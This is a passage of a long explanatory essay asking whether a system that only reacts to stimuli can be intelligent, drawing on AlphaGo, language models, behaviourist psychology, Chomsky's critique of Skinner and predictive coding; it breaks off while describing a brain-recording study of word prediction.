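# Whether a system that only reacts to stimuli can count as intelligent

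## What does it mean to say that a system only reacts?

Philosophers of artificial intelligence ask whether a system that only reacts to stimuli can count as intelligent. The question arises because people often deny that a computer program is intelligent on the grounds that it seems only to take an input, run a calculation and return an output. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a professional Go player in 2015, receives a board position and returns a move. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, receives a text and returns the next piece of it.

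The charge that a system only reacts is worded in several ways. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) describes language models as having no minds and being, at their core, "autoregressive statistical models". (Autoregressive models produce text one piece at a time, adding each piece to the next input.) *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), an experimental paper on the text that models produce, answers the objection under the heading "Reaction, Not Cognition". In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin lists related slogans, including "just autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots", a name for systems that string likely words together without regard to meaning.

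A common reply is that people also only react. Light and sound reach a person's senses, the nervous system processes them, and the person speaks or moves. If that is all people do, and people are intelligent, then "it only reacts" is not a good reason to deny that a machine is intelligent. The strength of this reply depends largely on what "reacts" means.

A stimulus is an input that reaches a system, and a response is the output or action it causes. Internal state is whatever inside the system carries over from earlier inputs and affects how it responds to the present one. A system without internal state follows a rule of the form *o* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the stimulus and *o* is the response. A system with internal state *s* follows *o* = *f*(*s*, *i*), and each input may also change the state, *s*′ = *g*(*s*, *i*), so the same stimulus can cause different responses at different times.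 The philosopher Ned Block makes a similar distinction in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with two lists of conditionals. One has the form "if this input, then this output", and the other adds internal states to the if-clauses, such as beliefs and desires or whether a machine's fuses are intact.

The simplest thermostat is a switch that turns the heating on when the room is below 19 °C and off when it is above. The temperature is the stimulus, turning the heating on or off is the response, and the device stores nothing from one moment to the next. Many real thermostats turn the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, so at 20 °C it may be on or off, depending on which limit the room last passed. These thermostats have one bit of internal state. Few people would call either device intelligent, and the extra bit doesn't seem to bring the second one any closer to intelligence.

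### From input to output in AlphaGo and in a language model

The stimulus for AlphaGo is a position on a 19 × 19 board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program chooses a move in response. A policy network, which is a neural network that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, first narrows down the moves worth looking at. Its probabilities guide a tree search, which examines possible continuations move by move. In each round, the program follows a promising line to the edge of what it has explored and scores the position there in two ways. A second network, the value network, estimates who will win, and a fast but less accurate move-picker plays the game out to the end to get a result. The program mixes the two scores and credits the combined score to every move along the line, so later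 rounds favour moves that have done well so far. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

A language model starts from a prompt, which software splits into tokens, or words and pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 splitting "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers in which the model calculates how much each earlier token matters to each later one. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which is called next-token prediction. In a simplified example from *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), the vocabulary has only three tokens and the output might be (0.01, 0.1, 0.89), so the third token is by far the most likely. A separate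 rule picks either the most likely token or a weighted random draw, the program adds that token to the text, and the procedure repeats with the longer text. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed throughout.

### Three senses of "only reacts"

Both programs fit the pattern of stimulus and response. But critics who say that a system only reacts can mean quite different things, and which systems the criticism applies to depends on what they mean.

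A system may be *prompted-only*: it does nothing until an input arrives. This sense is the easiest to apply to language models, and even their champions accept that it fits. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, that current models have general intelligence. But they grant, in a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that the models do not "initiate action unprompted, as humans do", and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user triggers a task. One trigger can still lead to many steps. Lin explains that in an agent, the surrounding software treats the model's output as an action, such as a database query, and puts the result into the next prompt. The model responds to that prompt, and the cycle repeats. Even a simple device can avoid being prompted-only,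 since an alarm clock rings hours after anyone last touched it.

A system may be *stateless*, meaning that its response depends only on the present input. A simple thermostat is stateless, and so is a single pass through a language model, because the pass doesn't change the weights. Whether a chatbot is stateless depends on what counts as part of it. Lin distinguishes the information that training has stored in the weights, the information in the current context (the conversation so far and any documents the software has fetched), and the records that a product keeps outside the model, such as user profiles. On his account, calling a model stateless means only that the information in the weights doesn't change in use. The chatbot as a whole does carry information from one turn to the next, because the software keeps the transcript and feeds it back to the model each time.

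The way a language model is packaged makes a measurable difference to performance. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model called Codex to online genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Each call to the model inside GeneGPT is still next-token prediction, so anyone making a claim about what the system can do has to specify whether they mean one pass of the model or the whole arrangement.

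Finally, a system may be *unmediated*, meaning that no model, plan or inference stands between the input and the response. The knee-jerk reflex is the usual human example. The full AlphaGo is clearly mediated, because it works through what would follow from a move before playing one. Its policy network alone is much harder to classify. It does no search and takes about 3 milliseconds to produce its probabilities. Even so, Silver and colleagues report that a version trained by playing against earlier versions of itself won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which runs 100,000 simulated games for every move. Perhaps training stored the results of lookahead in the network, so that it needs none when it plays. Or perhaps something in its thirteen layers counts as inference. The win rate is consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them requires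 evidence about what happens inside the network.

| System | Prompted-only | Stateless | Unmediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo's policy network alone | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Full AlphaGo | Depends on set-up | Depends on set-up | No |
| One pass of a language model | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Language model in conversation | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Person | Disputed | No | No, apart from reflexes |

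The policy network counts as stateless even though the history of the game can affect its choice, because it receives that history as part of its current input. The full AlphaGo builds a search tree while it chooses a move, and each round of search depends on the earlier ones. It carries the results over to its next turn only if the program keeps the tree, and it is idle between turns unless it goes on searching while the opponent thinks. An engineer could set up a Go program either way, so it would be odd if whether the program counts as intelligent depended on these choices.

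For a language model in conversation, the last column is also disputed because the model can write out intermediate steps before its answer, and those steps become part of the input for everything it writes next. Some observers regard this as reasoning on paper. Critics reply that each step is only more predicted tokens, and that linking many unmediated responses in a chain doesn't make the process mediated.

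The person's first cell in the table is less clearly a "no" than it may look. People do start things that nobody asked them to start, but some input is always reaching them, even if it is only hunger or the pressure of a chair. Someone who believes that humans only react can therefore always point to a stimulus, though that stimulus may not explain the action.

### Four conceptions of intelligence

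How much harm the charge does also depends on what intelligence is. The word here does not refer to the thing that makes one person cleverer than another. Block glosses the relevant sense as, roughly, the possession of thought or reason. Researchers and philosophers have spelled it out in at least four ways:

- On a conception that goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), intelligence is the capacity to behave sensibly in response to whatever stimuli come along.
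- On Block's own conception, behaviour counts as intelligent only if the right kind of inner processing produces it.
- The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
- François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

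The first of these is Turing's only in a loose sense. Block worded it in terms of sensible responses to stimuli, to put the idea in its most defensible form before attacking it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, points out that Turing hardly uses the word "intelligence" after his paper's title and instead asks whether machines can think. In Turing's test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, reads the test as a replacement for questions about thinking and intelligence. If he is right, Turing wasn't offering a definition.

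On the first conception, intelligence is reacting sensibly across the board, so the complaint that a machine only reacts is not an objection. Much the same is true on Legg and Hutter's conception, which defines intelligence by results, although a system that waits for a prompt will miss any goal that requires it to act first. For Block, the third sense is the one that matters, because a system with almost nothing between input and output would lack the right kind of processing. On Chollet's conception, statelessness seems to be the serious defect, since a system that retains nothing cannot improve with practice. Language models are hard to classify even on that conception, because, as Millière and Buckner describe, a model can pick up a task such as translating into French from a few worked examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

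None of the four is a conception of consciousness. A system is conscious if it has experiences, that is, if there is something it is like to be that system. Knowing whether a system is conscious does not automatically settle whether it is intelligent. In Lin's view, current models have no conscious experience but do have substantial "functional understanding" in bounded domains, by which he means roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. Someone who says that a chatbot has no experiences, and so is not intelligent, may be right about the experiences and wrong about the intelligence. One could hold that intelligence requires consciousness, but that claim needs a separate argument, because it does not follow from the observation that a system only reacts.

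### The parity argument

The reply that people only react too is easier to judge when each step is on the page.

1. Human beings only react: whatever a person does is a response that stimuli, past and present, bring about.
2. Human beings are intelligent.
3. So some things that only react are intelligent (from 1 and 2).
4. So the fact that a system only reacts is not enough to show that it lacks intelligence (from 3).

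Almost everyone grants premise 2. Chen and colleagues note that some people think general intelligence does not exist, even in humans, but set that view aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. The argument depends mainly on premise 1, and different writers have used quite different claims as that premise.

Rapaport responds to the claim that a language model "really" only stitches words together by probability. He says that what humans really do is fire neurons, and almost everyone agrees that this produces meaning. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the underlying mistake of concluding that a system cannot have a mental capacity merely because its workings can be described in humbler terms. A piano, for example, is only hammers hitting strings, yet it produces harmony. Millière and Buckner add that such an argument could work if the critic had evidence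 that a system of the humbler kind cannot have the capacity.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that critics who call language models mere predictors are confusing levels. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet nobody doing a sum is thinking about reproduction. Within a lifetime, he argues, the brain learns largely by predicting what the senses will deliver next, much as a language model learns by predicting tokens, but this doesn't describe the steps of the thinking that results in either case. So a person is a mere predictor at the same level as the machine, and the machine may, like the person, be doing ordinary arithmetic at another level. Alexander allows that the analogy between the two kinds of prediction is close but not exact.

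The modest version relies on almost no psychology, since nobody denies that brains consist of firing neurons, but the bold version depends on a claim about how people learn that could be false.

If some version of the parity argument is sound, human beings only react and yet are intelligent, which refutes the critic's principle that whatever only reacts is not intelligent. The argument doesn't show that whatever only reacts is intelligent, and the thermostat is a counterexample to that claim. On a graded conception of intelligence such as Legg and Hutter's, though, a thermostat might score slightly above zero, but that would do little to support a case for AlphaGo. Someone who accepts the parity argument can therefore still deny that language models are intelligent, as long as the denial rests on something other than the fact that they only react.

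A more careful critic can keep part of the original complaint. Most things that only react, such as doorbells, thermostats and mousetraps, are not intelligent, so on learning that an unfamiliar device only reacts, one might reasonably bet that it isn't either. A single counterexample does not overturn that bet, but more specific knowledge about the device can weaken it. The label "only reacts" provides little of that knowledge, so it is little help to either side. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* makes the related point that, in experiments, next-token prediction does not on its own explain why a model's output shows one pattern and not another, or why three models with different training should diverge.

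The more serious problem is equivocation, because the argument uses "react" in two senses. Premise 1 is safest when "react" is very broad, so that a system reacts if its inputs and internal state together cause its outputs. People react in that sense, but so does everything else in the table, and so does a river when it rains. A critic who called AlphaGo's policy network merely reactive probably meant something narrower, such as that it carries nothing over from one move to the next, or that it plays without a plan. Pointing out that human behaviour has causes doesn't answer that criticism. A reply would need premise 1 to be true in the narrow sense, which means people would have to be stateless, or act without any model, plan or inference, and those claims are far from obviously true.

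Critics equivocate too. Suppose a critic objects that a system has no plan, and then, when shown AlphaGo's search, replies that this is only more computation. The critic has moved from the narrow sense of "only reacts" to the broad one. The modest version of the parity argument works well against the broad complaint.

Block faced an extreme form of the parity reply. He had described an imaginary machine that converses sensibly but that he considered wholly unintelligent because of how it produces its answers. He then imagined an objector asking what he would say if people turned out to process information the same way. He compared this to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can admit that God would exist in that case and still be an atheist. Block could likewise admit that his machine would be intelligent if people worked as it does, at least if "intelligence"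 refers to whatever goes on in people. But he denied that people work that way, and he took this denial to be an empirical claim supported by common sense and cognitive psychology. Premise 1 is also an empirical claim if "react" is used in any sense narrow enough to trouble the critic.

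## Is human behaviour just stimulus and response?

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists believed something close to premise 1 of the parity argument, in a fairly narrow sense of "react". These behaviourists tried to explain what people and animals do in terms of stimuli and the responses that follow, without referring to the mind. If they were right, the complaint that a machine has no plan or inference between input and output would apply to people too.

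### What Watson and Skinner claimed

John B. Watson wrote behaviourism's manifesto, *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), after nearly twelve years of experiments on animals. He urged psychologists to stop studying consciousness and to aim instead at predicting and controlling behaviour. In a complete psychology, he wrote, one could predict the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response. He called this statement "crass and raw in the extreme" and thought that the psychology of an educated European would take him several lifetimes. But he expected to use the same general approach as he had with wild birds, whose reactions he had partly controlled by using the nest and the egg as stimuli.

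Watson argued that thinking is movement too, even though a person can do it in a quiet room with no obvious stimulus. He proposed that thoughts are motor habits in the larynx, faint versions of the movements of speech, and that the sensation from each movement sets off the next. He concluded that there are no "centrally initiated processes", meaning that nothing starts in the brain itself. On this view people are prompted-only and largely unmediated. They are not stateless, because past stimuli leave habits behind, and Watson relied on habits throughout.

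B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the next generation, changed the theory by separating reflexes, which a particular stimulus elicits, from operants, which an animal produces without any obvious stimulus. The phrase "stimulus and response" tends to hide this distinction. Skinner mostly studied operants. The linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) explains Skinner's system in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* before attacking it. In Skinner's standard experiment, a rat in a box sooner or later presses a bar, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat then presses more often. The pellet is a reinforcer because it strengthens the response it follows. If pellets come only while a light is flashing, the rat learns to press only then. But the light is only the occasion for pressing, and it doesn't force the rat to press in the way that a tap below the kneecap forces a kick.

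Conditioning explains a lot of behaviour in laboratory experiments. Experimenters can quickly get a rat or a pigeon to do something quite complicated by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it. Skinner worked out how the timing and frequency of rewards affect behaviour. Animals rewarded only now and then usually keep responding for longer after the rewards stop than those rewarded every time, which probably helps to explain why people keep playing slot machines. Chomsky did not dispute the laboratory findings, and he granted that psychologists had a real understanding of conditioning.

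Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) extended the theory to speech. He hoped to predict what speakers say from the stimuli around them and their history of reinforcement. On his account, when someone hears a piece of music and says "Mozart", or sees a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the music or painting control the response. He also held that listeners reinforce speech by how they react, and that a child alone in the nursery reinforces its own babbling when it makes sounds it has heard from others. Chomsky points out that the book makes no direct reference to experiments. Skinner extended results about rats and pigeons to conversation by analogy.

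### Learning without reward

Some of the earliest evidence against the strict version came from experiments on rats. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of this research, recounts that stimulus-response theorists liked to compare the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. On this view, a rat learns a maze by strengthening a connection between each junction and the correct turn. Many theorists added that only reward can strengthen these connections.

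In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether learning needs reward by running three groups of rats through a difficult maze. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found it only from day 11 onwards (Ormrod, 2008, *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*). Each rat ran once a day for 17 days, according to two textbook figures, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* and *Latent Learning*. If learning needs reward, the third group should have started to improve only after day 11, and as slowly as the first group had at the beginning.

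Instead, the third group made about as few wrong turns on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. By then the always-fed rats had been rewarded eleven times and the third group once. A single meal at the end of the maze can hardly have built up the right connection at every junction overnight, so the rats must have learned much of the layout earlier, when it had little effect on their behaviour. Tolman called this latent learning. He concluded that reward affects whether an animal uses what it knows more than it affects whether the animal learns.

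Defenders of reinforcement replied to such experiments that rats may have a drive to explore, which wandering around the maze satisfies, so the supposedly unrewarded runs carried a reward after all. That could be true, but as Chomsky says of such replies, they have little content if the only evidence for the drive is that the animals learned. Later experiments gave somewhat conflicting results, though by 1959 few investigators still doubted that latent learning occurs. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, a recent paper, notes that rats show latent learning even in mazes with doors that stop them from retracing their steps, but that the design of the unrewarded period greatly affects how well they learn later.

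It is less clear what the rats had learned. Tolman thought that they had a cognitive map, an internal layout of the maze that they could use to find new routes. In a 1946 experiment, he and two colleagues trained rats on a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and offered 18 other alleys. Most stimulus-response theorists would have predicted a choice close to the old route, but more rats chose an alley that pointed towards the food than any other. This would be much better evidence for a map than latent learning is if the result were reliable, but *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of attempts to repeat the experiment, finds that it replicates poorly and provides little evidence that rats take such shortcuts. This does not undermine the evidence for latent learning, because a rat could know which junction leads to which without having anything like a map.

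Tolman objected to what stimulus-response theory left out, but he did not oppose behaviourism as a whole. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that later readers have distorted his work by treating it as a break with the movement. According to a former student quoted in *Place vs. Response Learning*, Tolman told a class that the theory needed an "O" for "organism" between the S and the R, and a "B" for "behavior" in place of the R, and he called the result the "SOB" theory.

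### Sequences that are too fast for feedback

Watson's account of thinking relied on a reflex chain, in which the sensation from each movement triggers the next. Behaviourists explained skilled action the same way. In 1951 the neurophysiologist Karl Lashley argued that this explanation could not be right. *The problem of serial order in behavior* (Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) reviews his case and the evidence gathered since.

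Lashley's best-known argument is that some movements follow each other too quickly for the sensation of one to trigger the next. He noted that a pianist's fingers can make sixteen strokes a second in a passage where the order keeps changing. That leaves about 60 milliseconds between strokes, and a person usually needs well over 100 milliseconds to react to a signal. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* makes the same point about typing. Lashley added that people and animals can still move without feedback from their muscles, and that slips often reveal what a person was about to do.

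The slips are also hard to explain if a behaviourist moves the chain inside the head, so that one motor command triggers the next without waiting for a sensation. When speakers swap two words by mistake, they nearly always swap a noun with a noun or a verb with a verb, which a simple chain of words gives no reason to expect. Rosenbaum and colleagues also mention a sports announcer who says "two out and one runs". The "s" has moved from "outs" to "run", but the announcer pronounces it as a "z", as English requires after "run". The announcer seems to have planned the plural before planning its sound.

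People also take longer to start a long sequence of movements than a short one. If the movements formed a simple chain, only the first would have to be ready at the start, so the length of the sequence should not matter. Rosenbaum and colleagues attribute the delay to the person preparing a plan with several levels before moving. They describe a plan as a memory for what is to come, and sensory feedback can still adjust the movement along the way.

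One of their own experiments shows the effect of internal state. Volunteers moved a hand-held rod to a target on a screen, sometimes around an obstacle. When an obstacle from the previous attempt was gone, they often still took a curved path. The curve was larger when obstacles had been more frequent and more recent, and it carried over to targets in other directions. The same display therefore led to different movements depending on earlier attempts. Even reflexes can work like this. If something presses on a walking cat's paw, the cat may bend or straighten the leg, depending on where the leg is in its stride.

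### Habits and goals

Latent learning does not show how much an animal's knowledge of outcomes affects its behaviour from moment to moment. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. Then they made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free pellets, so that each group came to dislike one kind. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but no pellets.

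The rats that had come to dislike the food they used to work for pressed the lever less than the other rats did. Both groups had the same lever and the same history of reward for pressing it. A simple link between the lever and pressing includes no information about what pressing produces, so it can't explain the difference. Nor could the rats have been learning that pressing now produced bad food, because it no longer produced any. They seem to have combined two pieces of knowledge, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed when it changes in this way after its outcome loses value, and a habit when it does not.

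Rats also form habits. In a 1982 follow-up, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500. After he spoiled the food, the rats with less training pressed the lever less, while the heavily trained ones kept pressing. Stimulus-response theory describes the second group fairly well. People can act out of habit in the same way, for example by driving towards their old office on the first day of a new job.

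Researchers have found it surprisingly difficult to produce the same change in people in the laboratory. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found that volunteers who had practised for three days kept responding for a snack after they had eaten their fill of it, whereas volunteers who had practised for one day did not. But Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to create habits through extra training and failed each time. People plainly have habits, but it is much less certain how much repetition it takes to form one and whether a few days in a laboratory is enough.

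Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) looked for both kinds of control in the same person, using what psychologists now call the two-step task. A player first chooses between two options. Each option leads to its own second screen about 70% of the time, and otherwise to the other option's screen. On the second screen the player chooses again and may win money, with odds that drift slowly during the game.

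The informative choices are the ones made after a rare switch. Suppose option A normally leads to the blue screen, but this time it leads to the green one, where the player wins. Someone who simply repeats whatever came before a reward will choose A again, while someone who uses a model of the game will choose B, because it is the better way to reach the green screen. The 17 volunteers did some of each. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but how much more likely depended on whether the route had been the common one or the rare one.

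Later work has shown that the results of Daw and colleagues don't settle the exact mixture of habit and planning. Thomas Akam and colleagues (2015) showed by simulation that some clever strategies that involve no looking ahead can produce the pattern that Daw and colleagues took as a sign of planning. If the volunteers used such strategies, even a theory on which people never plan could fit the results. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) found that players relied almost entirely on the model when the game was explained more fully. Some of the apparent habit in the original study may therefore have been confusion about the rules, in which case people plan more than its results suggest.

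### Chomsky's objection to "stimulus"

So far the behaviourist's claim has been definite enough to be proved wrong. Chomsky's main objection to Skinner was that the theory is often too vague to test when it is applied outside the laboratory.

Chomsky started from a dilemma about how to define "stimulus" and "response". A psychologist could count every physical event that reaches a person as a stimulus and everything the person does as a response. On these broad definitions, nobody has shown that responses depend on stimuli in a lawful way, because attention and whim make so much difference. Alternatively, the psychologist could use the words only where a lawful connection exists. Responses then follow stimuli by definition, but most of what people do does not count as a response. Chomsky accused Skinner of using the narrow definitions to present his work as scientific while drawing his examples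 from everyday life, where those definitions do not apply.

A visitor who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" might just as well have said that it was hanging too low, or that it clashed with the wallpaper, or asked whether a companion remembered last summer's camping trip. Skinner could say each time that a different property of the painting controlled the response. But there are as many properties as there are descriptions, so he can always find one that fits, though only after hearing the response. As Chomsky wrote, "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response", so the theory can accommodate any remark but cannot predict what the visitor will say.

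Chomsky made the same complaint about reinforcement. Skinner had written that artists are reinforced by the effect of their work on others, and that writers may be reinforced by readers centuries later. In such cases the reinforcer need not reach the person, or even exist, as long as the person hopes for it. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way to say that X wants or likes Y. This would bring back the mental vocabulary that behaviourists had promised to avoid.

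The objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to every use of "stimulus". Watson had described how to find out which property of a light an animal responds to. The experimenter trains the animal to go to one of two coloured lights, then varies the brightness and the wavelength separately to see which change upsets the choice. An experimenter could do something similar with paintings, and might well discover in advance what makes people say "Dutch". Chomsky allowed for "highly artificial cases" of this kind. But varying the painting won't reveal why it reminded this visitor of the camping trip, because that depends on what the visitor remembers.

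Part of Chomsky's review also attacks the idea that learning requires reducing a drive such as hunger, although Chomsky mentions in passing that Skinner rejected that idea. The behaviourist Kenneth MacCorquodale complained about this in a 1970 reply. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect the argument about the painting.

### Can the stimulus be inside the head?

A behaviourist can easily explain the remark about the camping trip by saying that the painting set off a memory, the memory was itself a stimulus, and the remark was a response to it. Watson had already treated thoughts as chains of tiny movements, and other behaviourists allowed for inner responses that nobody can observe.

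In *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1975) gives a stimulus-response account of a learner who looks at a line drawing, goes through a series of hidden responses, and then says whether the drawing belongs to some category. The only feedback is whether the final answer was right. Suppes had already shown that a model of this kind can learn to match a finite automaton, an abstract machine with finitely many states, on such recognition tasks. He accepted unobserved memory structures and devices for producing and understanding language. He also said the choice between calling the hidden steps "responses" and calling them "internal states" was only a matter of terminology.

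If memories, plans and intentions can all count as internal state, as that remark allows, people only react in the very broad sense in which a river reacts to rain. Latent learning, Lashley's pianist and the rats that went off their pellets no longer count against the claim, but only because hardly anything could. Suppes's theory is still testable, because his axioms specify when a connection forms and when it breaks, but the bare statement that human behaviour is "all stimulus and response" is not.

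Chomsky would not have objected to the broad claim that behaviour depends on past stimuli. He wrote that anyone who studies the causes of behaviour will try to describe the response as a function of past inputs, and that this only defines the problem. He and Skinner disagreed about how complicated the function is and how much the organism contributes to it.

### Activity without a stimulus

The human brain is active even when no stimulus prompts it. Marcus Raichle, a neurologist, points out in *The Brain's Dark Energy* (2006) that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. He estimated that responding to momentary demands from the environment may add as little as 0.5% to 1% to the brain's energy budget. Much of the rest supports signalling between neurons, so it is not all upkeep. According to one theory, predictive coding, a lot of this activity consists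 of predictions about the next sensory input.

The energy figures rule out the idea that the brain is idle between stimuli, but they do not show that people act without stimuli. A small increase in energy use could make a large difference to what someone does, and a volunteer "resting" in a scanner can still hear the machine.

Experimenters can keep a fly's surroundings constant more easily than a person's. Alexander Maye and colleagues, in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), fixed fruit flies to a device that measured their attempts to turn, and surrounded them with a plain white drum. The flies kept trying to turn left and right although nothing they could see had changed. The timing of the turns did not look like random noise, and its pattern fitted a nonlinear process inside the fly, in which small differences can grow into large ones.

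Maye and colleagues compared the timing of the flies' turns to a Lévy pattern, in which many short intervals come with a few very long ones. This comparison needs caution, because in the same year Andrew Edwards and colleagues reanalysed similar claims about albatrosses, bumblebees and deer and found that the data did not support them. Their criticism concerns the shape of the pattern, not whether the flies turned. A more basic difficulty is that a white drum removes only changes in what the fly sees. The fly still feels its own wingbeats and the tether, and it may be getting hungry, so some stimuli remain. But a constant stimulus does not explain why the fly turns left at one moment and right at the next, so the explanation has to include what is going on inside the fly.

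### Which parts of human behaviour only react?

What someone does depends on the current stimulus, but also on what they have learned, what they remember and sometimes just on the last movement they made. The behaviourists never said that behaviour depends on the current stimulus alone.

Whether people act only when prompted depends on what counts as a prompt. Some stimulus is always present before a person acts, but often no change in the surroundings sets off the action.

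The remaining sense, in which a response is unmediated, fits some of what people do. It fits the knee-jerk reflex and, fairly well, strong habits, which continue whether or not their outcome is still worth having. It does not fit a player who uses a model of the game to choose between options, or the announcer who had the plural ready before its sound was ready. It fits conversation worst, apart from greetings and other set phrases.

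Defenders of the parity argument can still argue that intelligent people do a great deal without planning it, so a single unmediated response does not show that the system behind it lacks intelligence. But the critic's objection was to systems that have only unmediated responses. A person made up entirely of reflexes and habits, who went on working for food that made them sick, would not be an obvious example of intelligence.

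## Is the human brain a next-token predictor?

Behaviourists explained human behaviour in terms of stimuli and rewards. Scott Alexander's version of the parity argument starts instead from the claim that people, like language models, learn largely by prediction.

### The same levels in a person and a language model

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander describes people and language models at several levels and claims that they match at each one. (A sense-datum is a single item of sensory input.)

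| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | A company, which wants profit |
| Learning rule | Predict the next sense-datum | Predict the next token |
| What learning produces | A world model, and procedures such as carrying the one | Probably a world model, and similar procedures |
| Low-level machinery | Circuits of neurons | Arithmetic on long lists of numbers |

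The outer process, which is evolution for brains and engineering for AI, supplies a way to learn, and most of the knowledge comes from experience. A genome can't contain the vocabulary of a child's native language or what the child's mother looks like, and AI companies found it inefficient to write down by hand everything a program should know.

The learning rule then rewards knowledge of whatever causes the input. The best way to predict what a tiger will look and sound like in the next second is to know that tigers pounce. Alexander suggests that children learn addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", though he admits this is an oversimplification.

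A system trained to predict can learn processes that aren't themselves about prediction. Similarly, evolution shaped the human brain for reproduction, yet a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander cites a study of how the language model Claude keeps track of line breaks. At the lowest level, this involves some strange geometry and nothing that resembles looking up how often one token follows another. The brain cells that track a person's location seem to use equally strange geometry.

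The match Alexander describes could fail if the brain doesn't learn by prediction in the way he says, or if two systems with similar learning rules still learn very different things.

### Learning from a wrong prediction

Alexander's claim about the brain relies on predictive coding. In Rao and Ballard's classic model of vision, summarised in *Language Processing as Cue Integration*, higher levels of the visual system send predictions to lower levels, which send back only the part of the input that the predictions missed. *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* describes how the theory extends to language, with sounds at the bottom, meaning at the top, and syllables, words and phrases in between.

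A toy example with two levels shows how the correction works. Suppose the higher level estimates the loudness of a sound as *r* = 10, and a connection of strength *w* = 1 turns this into a prediction, *wr* = 10. The signal from the ear is *x* = 14, so the error is *e* = *x* − *wr* = 4. In perception, which is fast, the brain revises its estimate by, say, a quarter of the error, which raises *r* to 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 11. In learning, which is slow, the brain changes the connection. An error of 3 remains, so with a learning rate of 0.001 the connection grows to 1 + 0.001 × 3 × 11 = 1.033. The next time the estimate is 11, the prediction will be about 11.4.

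The loss, *L* = −ln *p*, measures a language model's error, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a podcast in which a photographer throws down some cookies to entice the monkeys. Given the story up to that point, the language model GPT-2 assigned "monkeys" a probability of 0.82, for a loss of about 0.20. If the next word had had a probability of 0.01, the loss would have been about 4.6.

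Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. The model calculates each token's probability from a score. The loss falls fastest when the actual token's score rises in proportion to 1 − *p*, here 0.18, and every other score falls in proportion to that token's own probability. If there were only one other possible token, and the score for "monkeys" rose by 0.18 while the other fell by 0.18, the probability of "monkeys" would rise to about 0.87 and the loss would fall to 0.14.

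Predictive coding and the training of a language model are related, since both change the system in proportion to the gap between what it predicted and what occurred. But in predictive coding every level has its own error and corrects itself, whereas a language model has a single error at its output, and the training software works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. According to predictive coding, a brain also uses its errors all the time to correct what it perceives, while a language model no longer needs the error once training ends.

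### Does the brain predict the next word?

Goldstein and colleagues looked for word prediction in the brains of nine people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes for medical reasons. The patients listened to a podcast without being asked to predict anything. The researchers represented each word as a vector that reflects how people use it, then fitted a regression that uses this vector to estimate the signal at each electrode at various times before and after the word began.

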